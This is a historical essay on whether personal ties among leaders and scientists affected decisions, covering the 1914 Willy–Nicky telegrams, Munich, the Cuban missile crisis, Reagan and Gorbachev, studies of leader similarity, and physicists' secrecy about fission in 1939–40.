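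The German historian Fritz Fischer rejected this view in 1961. He argued that Germany's leaders had wanted a European war and used telegrams in the kaiser's name to build a record of Russian guilt. He called Wilhelm's efforts for peace a theatrical performance. John Röhl, the kaiser's biographer, largely agreed. Germany did use the telegrams to blame Russia, printing them in *The German White-Book (1914)*, subtitled "How Russia and her Ruler betrayed Germany's confidence". According to Žukas, more recent historians treat the exchange as one episode among many rather than a turning point.

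These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Wilhelm's proposal of 28 July and his private fury two days later are hard to explain if he was only acting. Even if Wilhelm was sincere, Bethmann Hollweg, who withheld part of the proposal and drafted the telegram, could still use him to prepare a case against Russia. The tsar's reversal of a military order within hours of his cousin's message is the best evidence that the tie itself had some effect. But Nicholas had already refused general mobilisation on 28 July for fear of provoking Germany. The telegram strengthened his existing reluctance, and an equally friendly message from a stranger might have done the same.

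### Did the tie fail, or did monarchs no longer decide?

Monarchs had lost much of their power by 1914. Benzell and Cooke cite an index of the limits on a ruler's authority, which runs from 1 (unlimited power) to 7. The average for Europe's monarchies rose from 1.875 in 1816 to 5.36 in 1900. In 1816, 11 of the 16 monarchies in the index had a ruler with unlimited authority, and by 1900 only two did. If kinship prevents wars by influencing rulers, its effect should shrink as rulers lose power. The estimated effect after 1800 is about a third smaller than the estimate for earlier centuries, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the two differ.

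This explanation fits George V well but the emperors less well. Nicholas could stop the mobilisation of the largest army in Europe with a single order, and he did. Wilhelm's signature put the German army in motion. But neither man controlled the officials who informed him, drafted his letters and carried out his instructions, a weakness that an index of formal powers does not measure. The German chancellor passed only part of Wilhelm's most promising idea on to Vienna, and Nicholas's advisers took only a day to undo what Wilhelm's telegram had achieved.

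The cousins had also stopped trusting each other well before the crisis. Benzell and Cooke describe growing suspicion between Wilhelm and Nicholas after Queen Victoria died in 1901. As he signed the mobilisation order, Wilhelm complained that George and Nicky had "played me false", and said his grandmother would never have allowed it. By then, the cousins had less goodwill toward each other than one would expect from their short genealogical distance.

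Benzell answered in an interview with Big Think that Franz Ferdinand's murder in Sarajevo broke an important connection. The Austrian heir was a personal friend of Wilhelm and a moderate on the Balkans, and Benzell believes he had used his connections to keep the peace. That may be true, but the explanation relies more on friendship and politics than on kinship as the study measures it. The study's list of people who died while linking two rulers through the shortest family chain has no entry for 1914.

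Franz Ferdinand's absence did matter in another way, because Wilhelm and Nicholas could not stop the war alone. The quarrel with Serbia was Austria's, and the decision lay with the 83-year-old Emperor Franz Joseph and his ministers. Franz Joseph rejected Wilhelm's offer of mediation as too late, saying that Russia had mobilised and Austrian troops were already marching.

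## Does rapport between heads of government change their decisions?

In July 1914 Wilhelm II and Nicholas II exchanged only telegrams, but modern leaders can meet in person within a day. Few of them are relatives, and rivals are often strangers until their first summit, so any tie between them has to form at their meetings. Leaders evidently think these meetings are worthwhile. *State Visits and Leader Survival* (Malis and Smith, 2020) reports that recent American presidents have spent a third of their days in office visiting or hosting foreign leaders.

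Two leaders have rapport when they are at ease with each other and each believes they can judge the other's intentions. Political scientists disagree about whether rapport affects what governments do and whether leaders judge each other accurately.

### Can leaders read each other's intentions?

Many scholars of international relations dismiss friendly talk between rivals because, as Fearon argued, a leader who plans to cheat will offer the same assurances as one who does not. But Holmes (2013) argues in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* that people learn a good deal about someone's intentions by meeting in person. His explanation involves mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when people act and when they watch someone else do the same thing. These cells may let an observer simulate the other person's state of mind. Neuroscientists dispute how much they contribute to understanding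 others, but people could pick up useful cues in person even if Holmes is wrong about the mechanism.

Holmes's *Face-to-face diplomacy* (2018) considers how meetings between leaders could ease the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparations for an attack. If leaders can recognise defensive intentions when they meet, they can avoid some of the arms races and crises that come from misjudging each other. Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that a distrustful leader will read a rival's concession as a trick, so even a gesture that requires real sacrifice may achieve nothing until the two leaders trust each other. Trust formed in person can change how they interpret each other's later actions. In *Social bonding in diplomacy* (2019), Holmes and Wheeler ask why some leaders bond and others do not, and look for the answer in how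 they interact rather than in their personalities.

Hall and Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch*, make the narrower claim that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions when deciding whether a rival is sincere. This could be true even if those impressions are worthless as evidence of sincerity.

*Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, an article from William & Mary, where Holmes teaches, lists the usual objections: leaders lie and change their minds, and their countries' governments and priorities change. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of laboratory experiments on detecting lies. They found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

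Suppose a leader initially thinks her rival is equally likely to be honest or lying, and her impressions are right 54% of the time. If he seems honest, she should raise her estimate only to 54%, well short of the 67% she would need to slow down in the assurance game described earlier. Five meetings that each gave her an independent impression of honesty would raise it to 69%. But the impressions would not be independent, because a rival who lies well at the first meeting will probably lie well at the fifth. Leaders may do better than people in a laboratory because they have intelligence reports and long conversations to go on, but they are also judging professional politicians, who may be harder to read.

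### Four ties, from Munich to the missile treaty

Four well-documented episodes differ in what passed between the two people and in whether the speaker could make it true.

| Tie | What it carried | Could the speaker deliver? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938 | An impression that Hitler would keep his word | Yes, but he did not intend to | Germany occupied Prague within six months |
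| Georgi Bolshakov and Robert Kennedy, 1961–62 | A false assurance about Soviet weapons in Cuba | No, and he probably did not know the truth | American aircraft photographed the missiles |
| Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin, October 1962 | A secret offer to remove missiles from Turkey | Yes, through his brother the president | Both sides withdrew missiles |
| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985–87 | Evidence that both wanted fewer nuclear weapons | Yes, with some effort | A treaty with inspections |

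### Chamberlain's opinion of Hitler

In September 1938 Adolf Hitler was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region where about three million German speakers lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had never met Hitler before he flew to Germany on 15 September and talked with him for about three hours, with only an interpreter present. Afterwards Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler, despite the ruthlessness in his face, seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word."

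A week later Chamberlain returned with British, French and Czechoslovak consent to the transfer Hitler had asked for. Hitler now demanded that German troops occupy the area almost at once. This angered Chamberlain but did not change his opinion of Hitler. On 24 September he told his cabinet that Hitler would not deliberately deceive someone he respected and had negotiated with. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, opposed the new terms the next day, and the cabinet declined to press the Czechs to accept them. At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed to a German occupation in stages over ten days. Chamberlain also persuaded Hitler to sign a declaration that their peoples wished never to go to war with each other again. In March 1939 the German army occupied the rest of the Czech lands.

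Chamberlain misjudged Hitler badly, but this may not have caused the Munich agreement. Britain's military chiefs had advised that nothing could stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, France was reluctant to fight, and most British people dreaded another war. A prime minister who thought Hitler a liar might have conceded the same territory to gain time. The misjudgement probably mattered more afterwards. At the end of October, Chamberlain told his cabinet that Munich gave Britain no reason to add to its rearmament programme, which made sense only if Hitler was likely to keep his word.

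Hitler also misjudged the leaders he met at Munich. In August 1939 he told his generals that he had seen his enemies there and that they were worms. Britain and France declared war on Germany less than two weeks later.

### An honest friend with a false message

Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington under cover as a journalist. In May 1961 he began meeting Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. They met dozens of times and liked each other, and Bolshakov visited Kennedy's home. Their meetings let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and President John F. Kennedy exchange messages without involving their foreign ministries. Robert Kennedy later credited this channel with helping to end a standoff between American and Soviet tanks in Berlin in October 1961.

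Bolshakov said that Khrushchev received him on the Black Sea coast in September 1962 and gave him a message for the Kennedys. In early October Bolshakov assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, but nuclear missiles that could reach Washington had already begun to arrive. An American spy plane photographed their launch sites on 14 October, and the Kennedys stopped relying on Bolshakov.

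Bolshakov almost certainly believed the message he carried from Khrushchev. Friendship makes a person's words more credible because lying puts the friendship at risk, but here Khrushchev was the one lying, and he was risking Bolshakov's friendship with Robert Kennedy rather than his own. Even if Kennedy could have read Bolshakov's mind, he would have found him sincere. A government can therefore deceive a rival most effectively through someone it has also deceived. The message did limited damage because the Americans kept flying reconnaissance missions over Cuba.

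### Robert Kennedy's offer of 27 October

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had given Robert Kennedy a similar assurance in September, and his government had not told him about the missiles either. Kennedy therefore had little reason to take Dobrynin's word when he invited the ambassador to his office on the evening of 27 October, the worst day of the crisis. That day a Soviet crew had shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed the pilot, and some of the president's advisers wanted to retaliate. Khrushchev had just publicly demanded that the United States remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey.

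Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. He added that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, but that the president could not say so publicly, since Turkey was an ally and the missiles were part of NATO's defences. Only a few American officials knew of this offer.

Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. He had probably decided to give way before Dobrynin's report reached him, because the loss of the plane and the American preparations for an invasion had convinced him that events were getting out of control. The secret offer seems to have made his retreat easier to bear rather than caused it.

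Dobrynin had been in Washington for only seven months, and he and Robert Kennedy were hardly friends. Kennedy was closer to Bolshakov, but his conversation with Dobrynin was more valuable because Dobrynin reported directly to the Soviet leadership, who knew that Kennedy spoke for the president. Kennedy's relationship with his brother was the personal tie that mattered most that evening.

Khrushchev tried to get the promise about Turkey in writing. Dobrynin delivered a letter stating it, but Kennedy gave it back, saying he could not risk such a document coming to light. But the Soviets did not have to rely entirely on his word. They could see whether the missiles left Turkey, which happened by April 1963, and could embarrass the president by revealing the offer if the missiles stayed. The Americans also checked that the Soviets kept their promise. Because Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors,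 American planes and ships photographed the Soviet missiles on the decks of departing freighters.

### Reagan and Gorbachev between Geneva and Washington

*Summit Meetings* (Druckman and Wallensteen, 2017) lists no summits between Ronald Reagan and a Soviet leader in Reagan's first term and five in his second. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between 1982 and 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, succeeded the last of them in March 1985. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November and spent part of the time by a fire with only their interpreters. They jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," but reached no agreement on weapons.

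The friendship between Reagan and Gorbachev grew more slowly than accounts of it tend to suggest. After their first conversation, Gorbachev described Reagan to his aides as a political dinosaur. After their second summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, he complained to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, of Reagan's "caveman outlook".

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep its tests of the system in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and both left visibly upset.

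At Reykjavik, rapport did not persuade Reagan or Gorbachev to give up anything he thought vital. But each learned exactly where the other would not move, and that the other was serious about getting rid of missiles, which few officials on either side had believed. According to Druckman and Wallensteen, Gorbachev accepted in principle a proposal by Reagan so sweeping that Reagan's own side urged him to withdraw or modify it. Officials then negotiated a treaty on the narrower question of intermediate-range missiles. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any such treaty also restrict the American missile defence programme, a change some of his scientific advisers had urged.

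Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Inspectors from each side counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction, and could visit former bases at short notice for 13 years. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. Reagan liked to repeat a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and at the signing Gorbachev teased him for saying it at every meeting.

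For decades Soviet governments had rejected inspections on their territory as spying, so Gorbachev's acceptance of them was better evidence of his intentions than anything he could have said in a private conversation. The United States had proposed the right to inspect almost any site. When the Soviets showed they were willing to accept this, American agencies realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own secret facilities, and the United States dropped the proposal.

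Gorbachev needed to cut military spending to reform the economy, and Reagan had begun to speak more warmly about the Soviet Union in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office. Both facts suggest that any two leaders with these aims were likely to reach some agreement. The death of Gorbachev's predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of personal ties, because it changed the Soviet leader's goals as well as his relationship with Reagan. The meetings most plausibly sped up agreement by persuading Reagan that Gorbachev's offers were genuine at a time when many American officials called them propaganda.

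The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile the treaty banned, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. By then the treaty had outlasted Reagan's presidency by 30 years and the Soviet Union by 28, so a friendship between the two signatories could not have kept it in force that long.

### Do similar leaders punish each other less?

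Individual episodes cannot show how often rapport helps, and researchers cannot measure it directly for large numbers of leaders. Several have instead measured how similar leaders' lives were before they took office, on the theory that people with similar backgrounds trust each other more easily. The newest such study, *Leader Similarity and International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch, 2025), compared 58 characteristics of each pair of leaders, including military service, schooling, occupation, parents and number of children. Its index is the correlation between the two leaders' characteristics and runs from −0.09 for the least similar pair to 1 for a perfect match. German chancellor Gerhard Schröder and Russian president Vladimir Putin scored 0.95.

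The full data cover 156 countries that could impose sanctions and 155 that could be targets, from 1970 to 2004. Sanctions were in force in 10.5% of the 293,594 yearly observations. The main estimates leave out sanctions by the United Nations and the European Union, over which a single leader has little control. They also compare the same two countries under different leaders and adjust for how readily the sanctioning country used sanctions that year. This deals with part of the selection problem, since a long friendship or feud between two countries cannot explain a change that comes with a new leader. But the method drops every pair of countries that always or never had sanctions, leaving 11,787 observations from 583 pairs.

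The chance of sanctions is 10.9 percentage points lower for perfectly matched leaders than for leaders with no similarity, after adjusting only for the target country's wealth, population and openness to the world. Adjusting also for democracy, human rights, coups and armed conflict in the target country reduces the difference to 4.5 points, with a 95% margin of about 4.9 points either way, so the range just includes zero.

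The drop from 10.9 to 4.5 points matters because a change of leader often comes with a change of regime. If a general overthrows an elected lawyer, he will probably have less in common with foreign elected leaders than the lawyer did, but they may punish him for the coup rather than for his different background. Gutmann and colleagues reply that controlling for political conditions may hide part of the true effect, since a leader who expects a similar counterpart to be lenient may behave worse. They treat the two estimates as rough upper and lower bounds.

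They estimate that a typical pair of countries has a 13.0% chance of sanctions when their leaders are least similar and a 4.9% chance when they are most similar. The University of Hamburg's *New Study on Sanctions* (2026), which summarises the version since published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, puts the ratio at more than three to one. Few real changes of leader shift similarity across that whole range. A typical difference in similarity in the main sample is about 0.35. At the lower estimate, that changes the chance of sanctions by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 9.3%.

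The effect also disappears when the study excludes sanctions meant to promote democracy, or when it excludes human rights sanctions and controls for political conditions. It therefore seems to arise mostly where leaders have the most discretion and the least at stake for their own security. Sparing a similar leader doesn't always help coordination either. In 2004 Schröder publicly vouched for Putin as a flawless democrat. Such favours might be common because people simply prefer their own group. In an experiment that Gutmann and colleagues cite, this preference accounted for 80% of people's bias towards their own ethnic group, and a belief that its members were more trustworthy accounted for only 20%. If leaders have the same bias, similarity makes them kinder to each other but no better informed.

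### Do similar leaders fight less?

The index of similarity comes from *Leader similarity and international conflict* (DiLorenzo and Rooney, 2025), which used it to study militarised disputes from 1946 to 2004 between pairs of countries with a realistic chance of fighting. A militarised dispute is an incident in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These disputes were significantly less common when the two leaders had more similar backgrounds, as were fatal disputes and full-scale wars.

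DiLorenzo and Rooney point out that most of these traits were fixed before the leader took office, so a later dispute cannot have caused them. They also give extra weight to comparisons between pairs that were about equally likely to fight, and use models to estimate how pairs come to be at risk. Still, countries choose their leaders with their enemies in mind. A threatened country may put a soldier in charge, and if its rival has a civilian leader, the two leaders will look dissimilar because of a conflict that was already developing.

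Barceló (2018), in *Are Western-Educated Leaders Less Prone to Initiate Militarized Disputes?*, examined one kind of shared experience, attending a university in a Western democracy. Among more than 900 leaders of 147 non-Western countries between 1947 and 2001, those who had done so were less likely to start militarised disputes. Barceló compares leaders of the same country, allows for events that affected all countries in a given year, and tries to account for how leaders come to power. But families that send a child to study in the West differ from other families in ways that statistical controls cannot fully capture. The result also concerns disputes with any country, so it may reflect these leaders' preferences more than their personal ties.

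None of the three studies shows that the leaders liked each other or had even met. Hitler and Chamberlain had little in common, but Wilhelm and Nicholas would have scored high on most of these traits.

### Do summits reduce conflict?

Druckman and Wallensteen counted every meeting between an American president and a Soviet or Russian leader from 1943 to 2014, a little over 100 in all. No meetings took place in 30 of the Cold War years. About 81% of the meetings took place from 1990 onwards, and the busiest year was 2010, when Barack Obama and Dmitri Medvedev met eight times. Druckman and Wallensteen compared the number of meetings each year with the number of armed conflicts that involved either country before, during and after that year.

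After the Cold War, years with more summits also had more wars. The correlations range from 0.65 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match, and are about the same before and after the meetings. Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that wars give leaders a reason to meet but that the meetings do not reduce the fighting. When they compared summits with conflicts a year later, the correlations fell to 0.29 to 0.50, which they think might reflect a delayed benefit.

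This evidence is only loosely related to rapport. The two countries never went to war with each other in those years, so the conflicts in the data were with third parties. A good relationship between the presidents might have prevented a clash between their countries without affecting any of those conflicts. The count also gives a ten-minute conversation in Brisbane in 2014 the same weight as three days in Tehran in 1943. Finally, the calculations use yearly totals and don't compare similar years with and without a summit, so apart from the time lags they do little to correct for selection.

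Leaders also meet for domestic political reasons. Fehrs (2024), in *The Cold War Tango*, explains the timing of American and Soviet summits by how secure the leaders were at home. Malis and Smith found that a visit with the American president makes a foreign leader much less likely to lose office, because it shows potential challengers that the leader is strong. They also found that few such visits occur in the same year as a militarised dispute. A naive comparison of all visits would therefore make meetings seem to promote peace, while the American–Russian record makes them seem useless. *When Heads of Government and State (HOGS) Fly* (Moyer and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first worldwide record of leaders' foreign trips, which may make a better test possible.

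Meetings may also be useful when the participants feel no warmth for each other. *Designing for peace* argues that governments learn about each other's interests and resolve through regular meetings of senior officials in regional economic organisations. Officials can learn this from a colleague they dislike, and the meetings continue when the participants change.

### When rapport mattered

The case for rapport is strongest where both governments already stood to gain from an agreement but doubted each other's sincerity, as in 1986 and 1987. Rapport did not create a shared interest between Chamberlain and Hitler, and where the shared interest was strong enough, leaders reached agreement without rapport. At Camp David in 1978, Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin disliked each other more the longer they talked. American president Jimmy Carter had to separate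 them and negotiate with one at a time, as Druckman and Wallensteen recount. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty the following year. Egyptian extremists murdered Sadat in 1981, but his successor kept the treaty, and an international force has monitored the Sinai border since 1982.

Rapport also fails when a leader doesn't control the people who would have to carry out his promises. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore for a warm meeting with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. At the time, Pakistani troops were secretly moving into positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and India had to fight to remove them that summer. Sharif said his generals had misled him, while the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who overthrew him that October, insisted that Sharif had known. If Sharif was telling the truth, Vajpayee had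 judged him correctly, but their rapport didn't prevent the fighting because Sharif didn't control his army.

Summits can give leaders more freedom at home. *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict* (Plithides, 2021) found that photographs of Donald Trump with Kim Jong Un in Singapore in 2018 made Americans less hostile towards North Korea. That could have helped Trump win support for a deal. But the two leaders' joint statement contained no specific commitments, their next summit ended without an agreement, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

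Leaders who are not known for friendliness toward a rival are often the best able to win support at home for an agreement with it. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev kissed on the cheek after signing a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1979. Critics in the Senate already thought Carter too trusting, and he gave up on ratification in January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Reagan had spent decades denouncing communism, so conservatives who opposed his treaty with Gorbachev found it hard to call him naive, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Gorbachev had more trouble with his generals, who objected when he agreed to scrap a new missile that they said fell below the treaty's range limit. But after a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister.

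## Did friendships among physicists slow the atomic bomb?

In 1939 physicists still decided for themselves what to publish, though they could not order a mobilisation or sign a treaty. Nuclear physics was a small field. Its leading members had trained in the same few places, above all Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, and many were friends. When some of them realised that an atomic bomb might be possible, they tried to keep the most dangerous results out of print. They wanted laboratories in the democracies to share results privately and hide them from Germany, not to stop everyone from building a bomb. The people who had to coordinate were therefore rivals for scientific credit who mostly feared the same enemy.

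### Why the number of neutrons mattered

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element about half as heavy. Their exiled colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the neutrons had split the uranium nucleus, a process they called fission. If each fission released more neutrons, and on average more than one of them split another nucleus, the reaction would grow by itself. With an average of 1.5, one fission would lead to more than 600 million in the fiftieth generation, but with 0.9 the reaction would die out.

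Many neutrons escape or get absorbed without splitting a nucleus, so a chain reaction depends on how many each fission releases. Half of the neutrons must cause another fission if each fission releases two, but fewer than a third must if each releases three and a half.

### Szilard's appeal to Paris

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that Szilard's British colleagues disliked secrecy, thought his chain reaction would not work and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patent.

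By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought that a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would work.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest group in Paris. He explained the danger and said he might later send a cable proposing that everyone stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to him. Fermi mentioned that he was working on fission and asked for help for a refugee colleague, but said nothing about secrecy. From his letter the French mainly learned that they had a competitor. No cable came, and in March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

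Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. In OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard recalls that the finding left him with little doubt "the world was headed for grief". The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops entered Prague. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay printing. Fermi thought scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he accepted a majority vote.

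When the French paper reached New York, Fermi said there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought the French would soon have to cooperate, because the Columbia physicists could read French results without sharing their own.

Szilard's friends meanwhile wrote to people they knew. The Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf was close to Hans Halban, one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, and on 31 March he sent Halban a telegram he and Szilard had drafted. They proposed that authors send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Eugene Wigner, Hungarian like Szilard, wrote to his brother-in-law Paul Dirac in Cambridge. Two prominent British physicists promised to support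 the plan, as did a group in Washington. Bohr, who was visiting America, doubted that secrecy could work but agreed to go along.

The French rejected the proposal to delay publication. They cabled around 5 April that it was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Washington group's discovery of neutrons from fission. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a different and harmless kind, emitted seconds after fission. Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish now. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Columbia's estimate was about two, and the true figure is about 2.5. By then Columbia had given up on secrecy and released its papers.

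### Why Joliot-Curie published

Weisskopf's friendship with Halban ensured that the French discussed his telegram seriously, but Halban did not run the laboratory. Weart reconstructs the group's reasons for refusing from letters and interviews. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his collaborators expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and they needed to be first in order to raise money for it. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, and the proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have convinced them. Even if the French had agreed, manuscripts circulating in four countries would probably have reached Germany.

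Wounded pride may also have influenced the French. They had probably seen an American news release that wrongly described their March discovery as a confirmation of the Washington group's work. They were also more interested in weapons than their later accounts suggest. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) notes that the French applied for a patent on a nuclear explosive in May 1939.

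The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government. In Germany, two groups of scientists wrote to the authorities, and an official research programme followed. But withholding the paper might have gained little time. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that the head of research at the German Army Ordnance Office had his staff collecting papers on fission as soon as the French published in March. In Leningrad, the physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague were also measuring the neutrons released in fission that spring, and nobody had asked them to withhold their results.

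### How American physicists stopped publishing in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld their work on fission, but those in neutral America kept publishing. Szilard tried to end this, starting with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editor not to print it. He also suggested that the government's new uranium committee compensate young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet established their reputations. The committee did very little. In April an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

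Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. He agreed only when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist whom both men respected, made the same request. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, falsely implying that there was an official policy, and Turner held his paper back.

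On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not seen its connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better method. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and proposed to one of its committees that someone keep track of fission research, and the committee made him chairman of a small group on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His group passed the papers around by mail, released the harmless ones and limited the rest to a few researchers. Breit promised that authors would eventually be able to publish under the original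 date, with thanks for their public spirit. Within weeks American journals had stopped printing anything sensitive about fission. The army began releasing withheld research in 1946, and the papers on the discovery of plutonium appeared that year (APS News, 2024).

Breit got the idea from long conversations with Szilard and Wigner, whom he had met in Berlin. But he told Weart in a 1975 interview, *Gregory Breit*, that he left Szilard out of the group because of prejudice against him. Szilard had argued longest for secrecy, but he was a liability once it needed wide support. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official 1945 account, secrecy took so long partly because the early efforts came mostly from foreign-born physicists, and American-born physicists were not used to thinking of their work as military.

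The 1939 plan and Breit's 1940 plan both protected authors' claims to have made a discovery first, so that provision cannot explain why only Breit's succeeded. The war explains much of the difference. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. American authors also had less to lose by withholding papers in 1940, because the British, French and Germans had already stopped publishing. The 1939 plan required each laboratory to trust all the others, whereas in 1940 a physicist who wanted to publish anyway needed an editor willing to help.

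### Did the secrecy mislead Germany about graphite?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen and was very scarce. The absorption figure for carbon that Pegram asked Fermi to withhold was 3.0 millibarns. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg arrived at 7.5, give or take 1, while a colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work. The German programme relied on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies later sabotaged and bombed.

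Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020) still said Bothe's result had profound consequences. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, recalculated the measurements and found Bothe was right about the graphite he had. Both sides had used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made most of their absorption values about a fifth too high.

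| Material | Wartime value (millibarns) | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite (Siemens) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purest American graphite (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940), 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |

The German graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe tested for impurities by burning a sample and measuring the ash, but much of the boron escapes in burning, so he attributed the absorption to the carbon. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled by the missing boron. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was probably too low for the commercial graphite he had used, and close to the value for pure carbon only by luck. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

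If Fermi had published in 1940, Bothe would probably have suspected his graphite sooner. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron impurity only a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged Hanle's finding and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and because the government gave graphite the highest wartime priority. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

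Park and his co-authors make the stronger case, and Reed has since co-written a paper that calls the choice of heavy water correct. One doubt still favours Weart, because a published figure could have led the Germans to look for better coke in the summer of 1940, when they were winning the war and had more resources to spare. Secrecy also hurt Germany's enemies, since British and Soviet scientists neglected graphite too.

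### Would Germany have used what it did not know?

The Berkeley letter of June 1940 offers a partial test, because the censors missed it and it reached Germany. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, had been considering element 93 as an explosive. According to Popp and colleagues, he learned from the letter that element 93 soon decays into element 94, or plutonium. A reactor could make plutonium from ordinary uranium, and chemists could then extract it, which avoided the enormous job of separating uranium's rare explosive isotope from the common one. Yet Germany did almost nothing with this valuable clue. The army's 1942 review listed no research on element 94 and mentioned it only in general remarks and an appendix.

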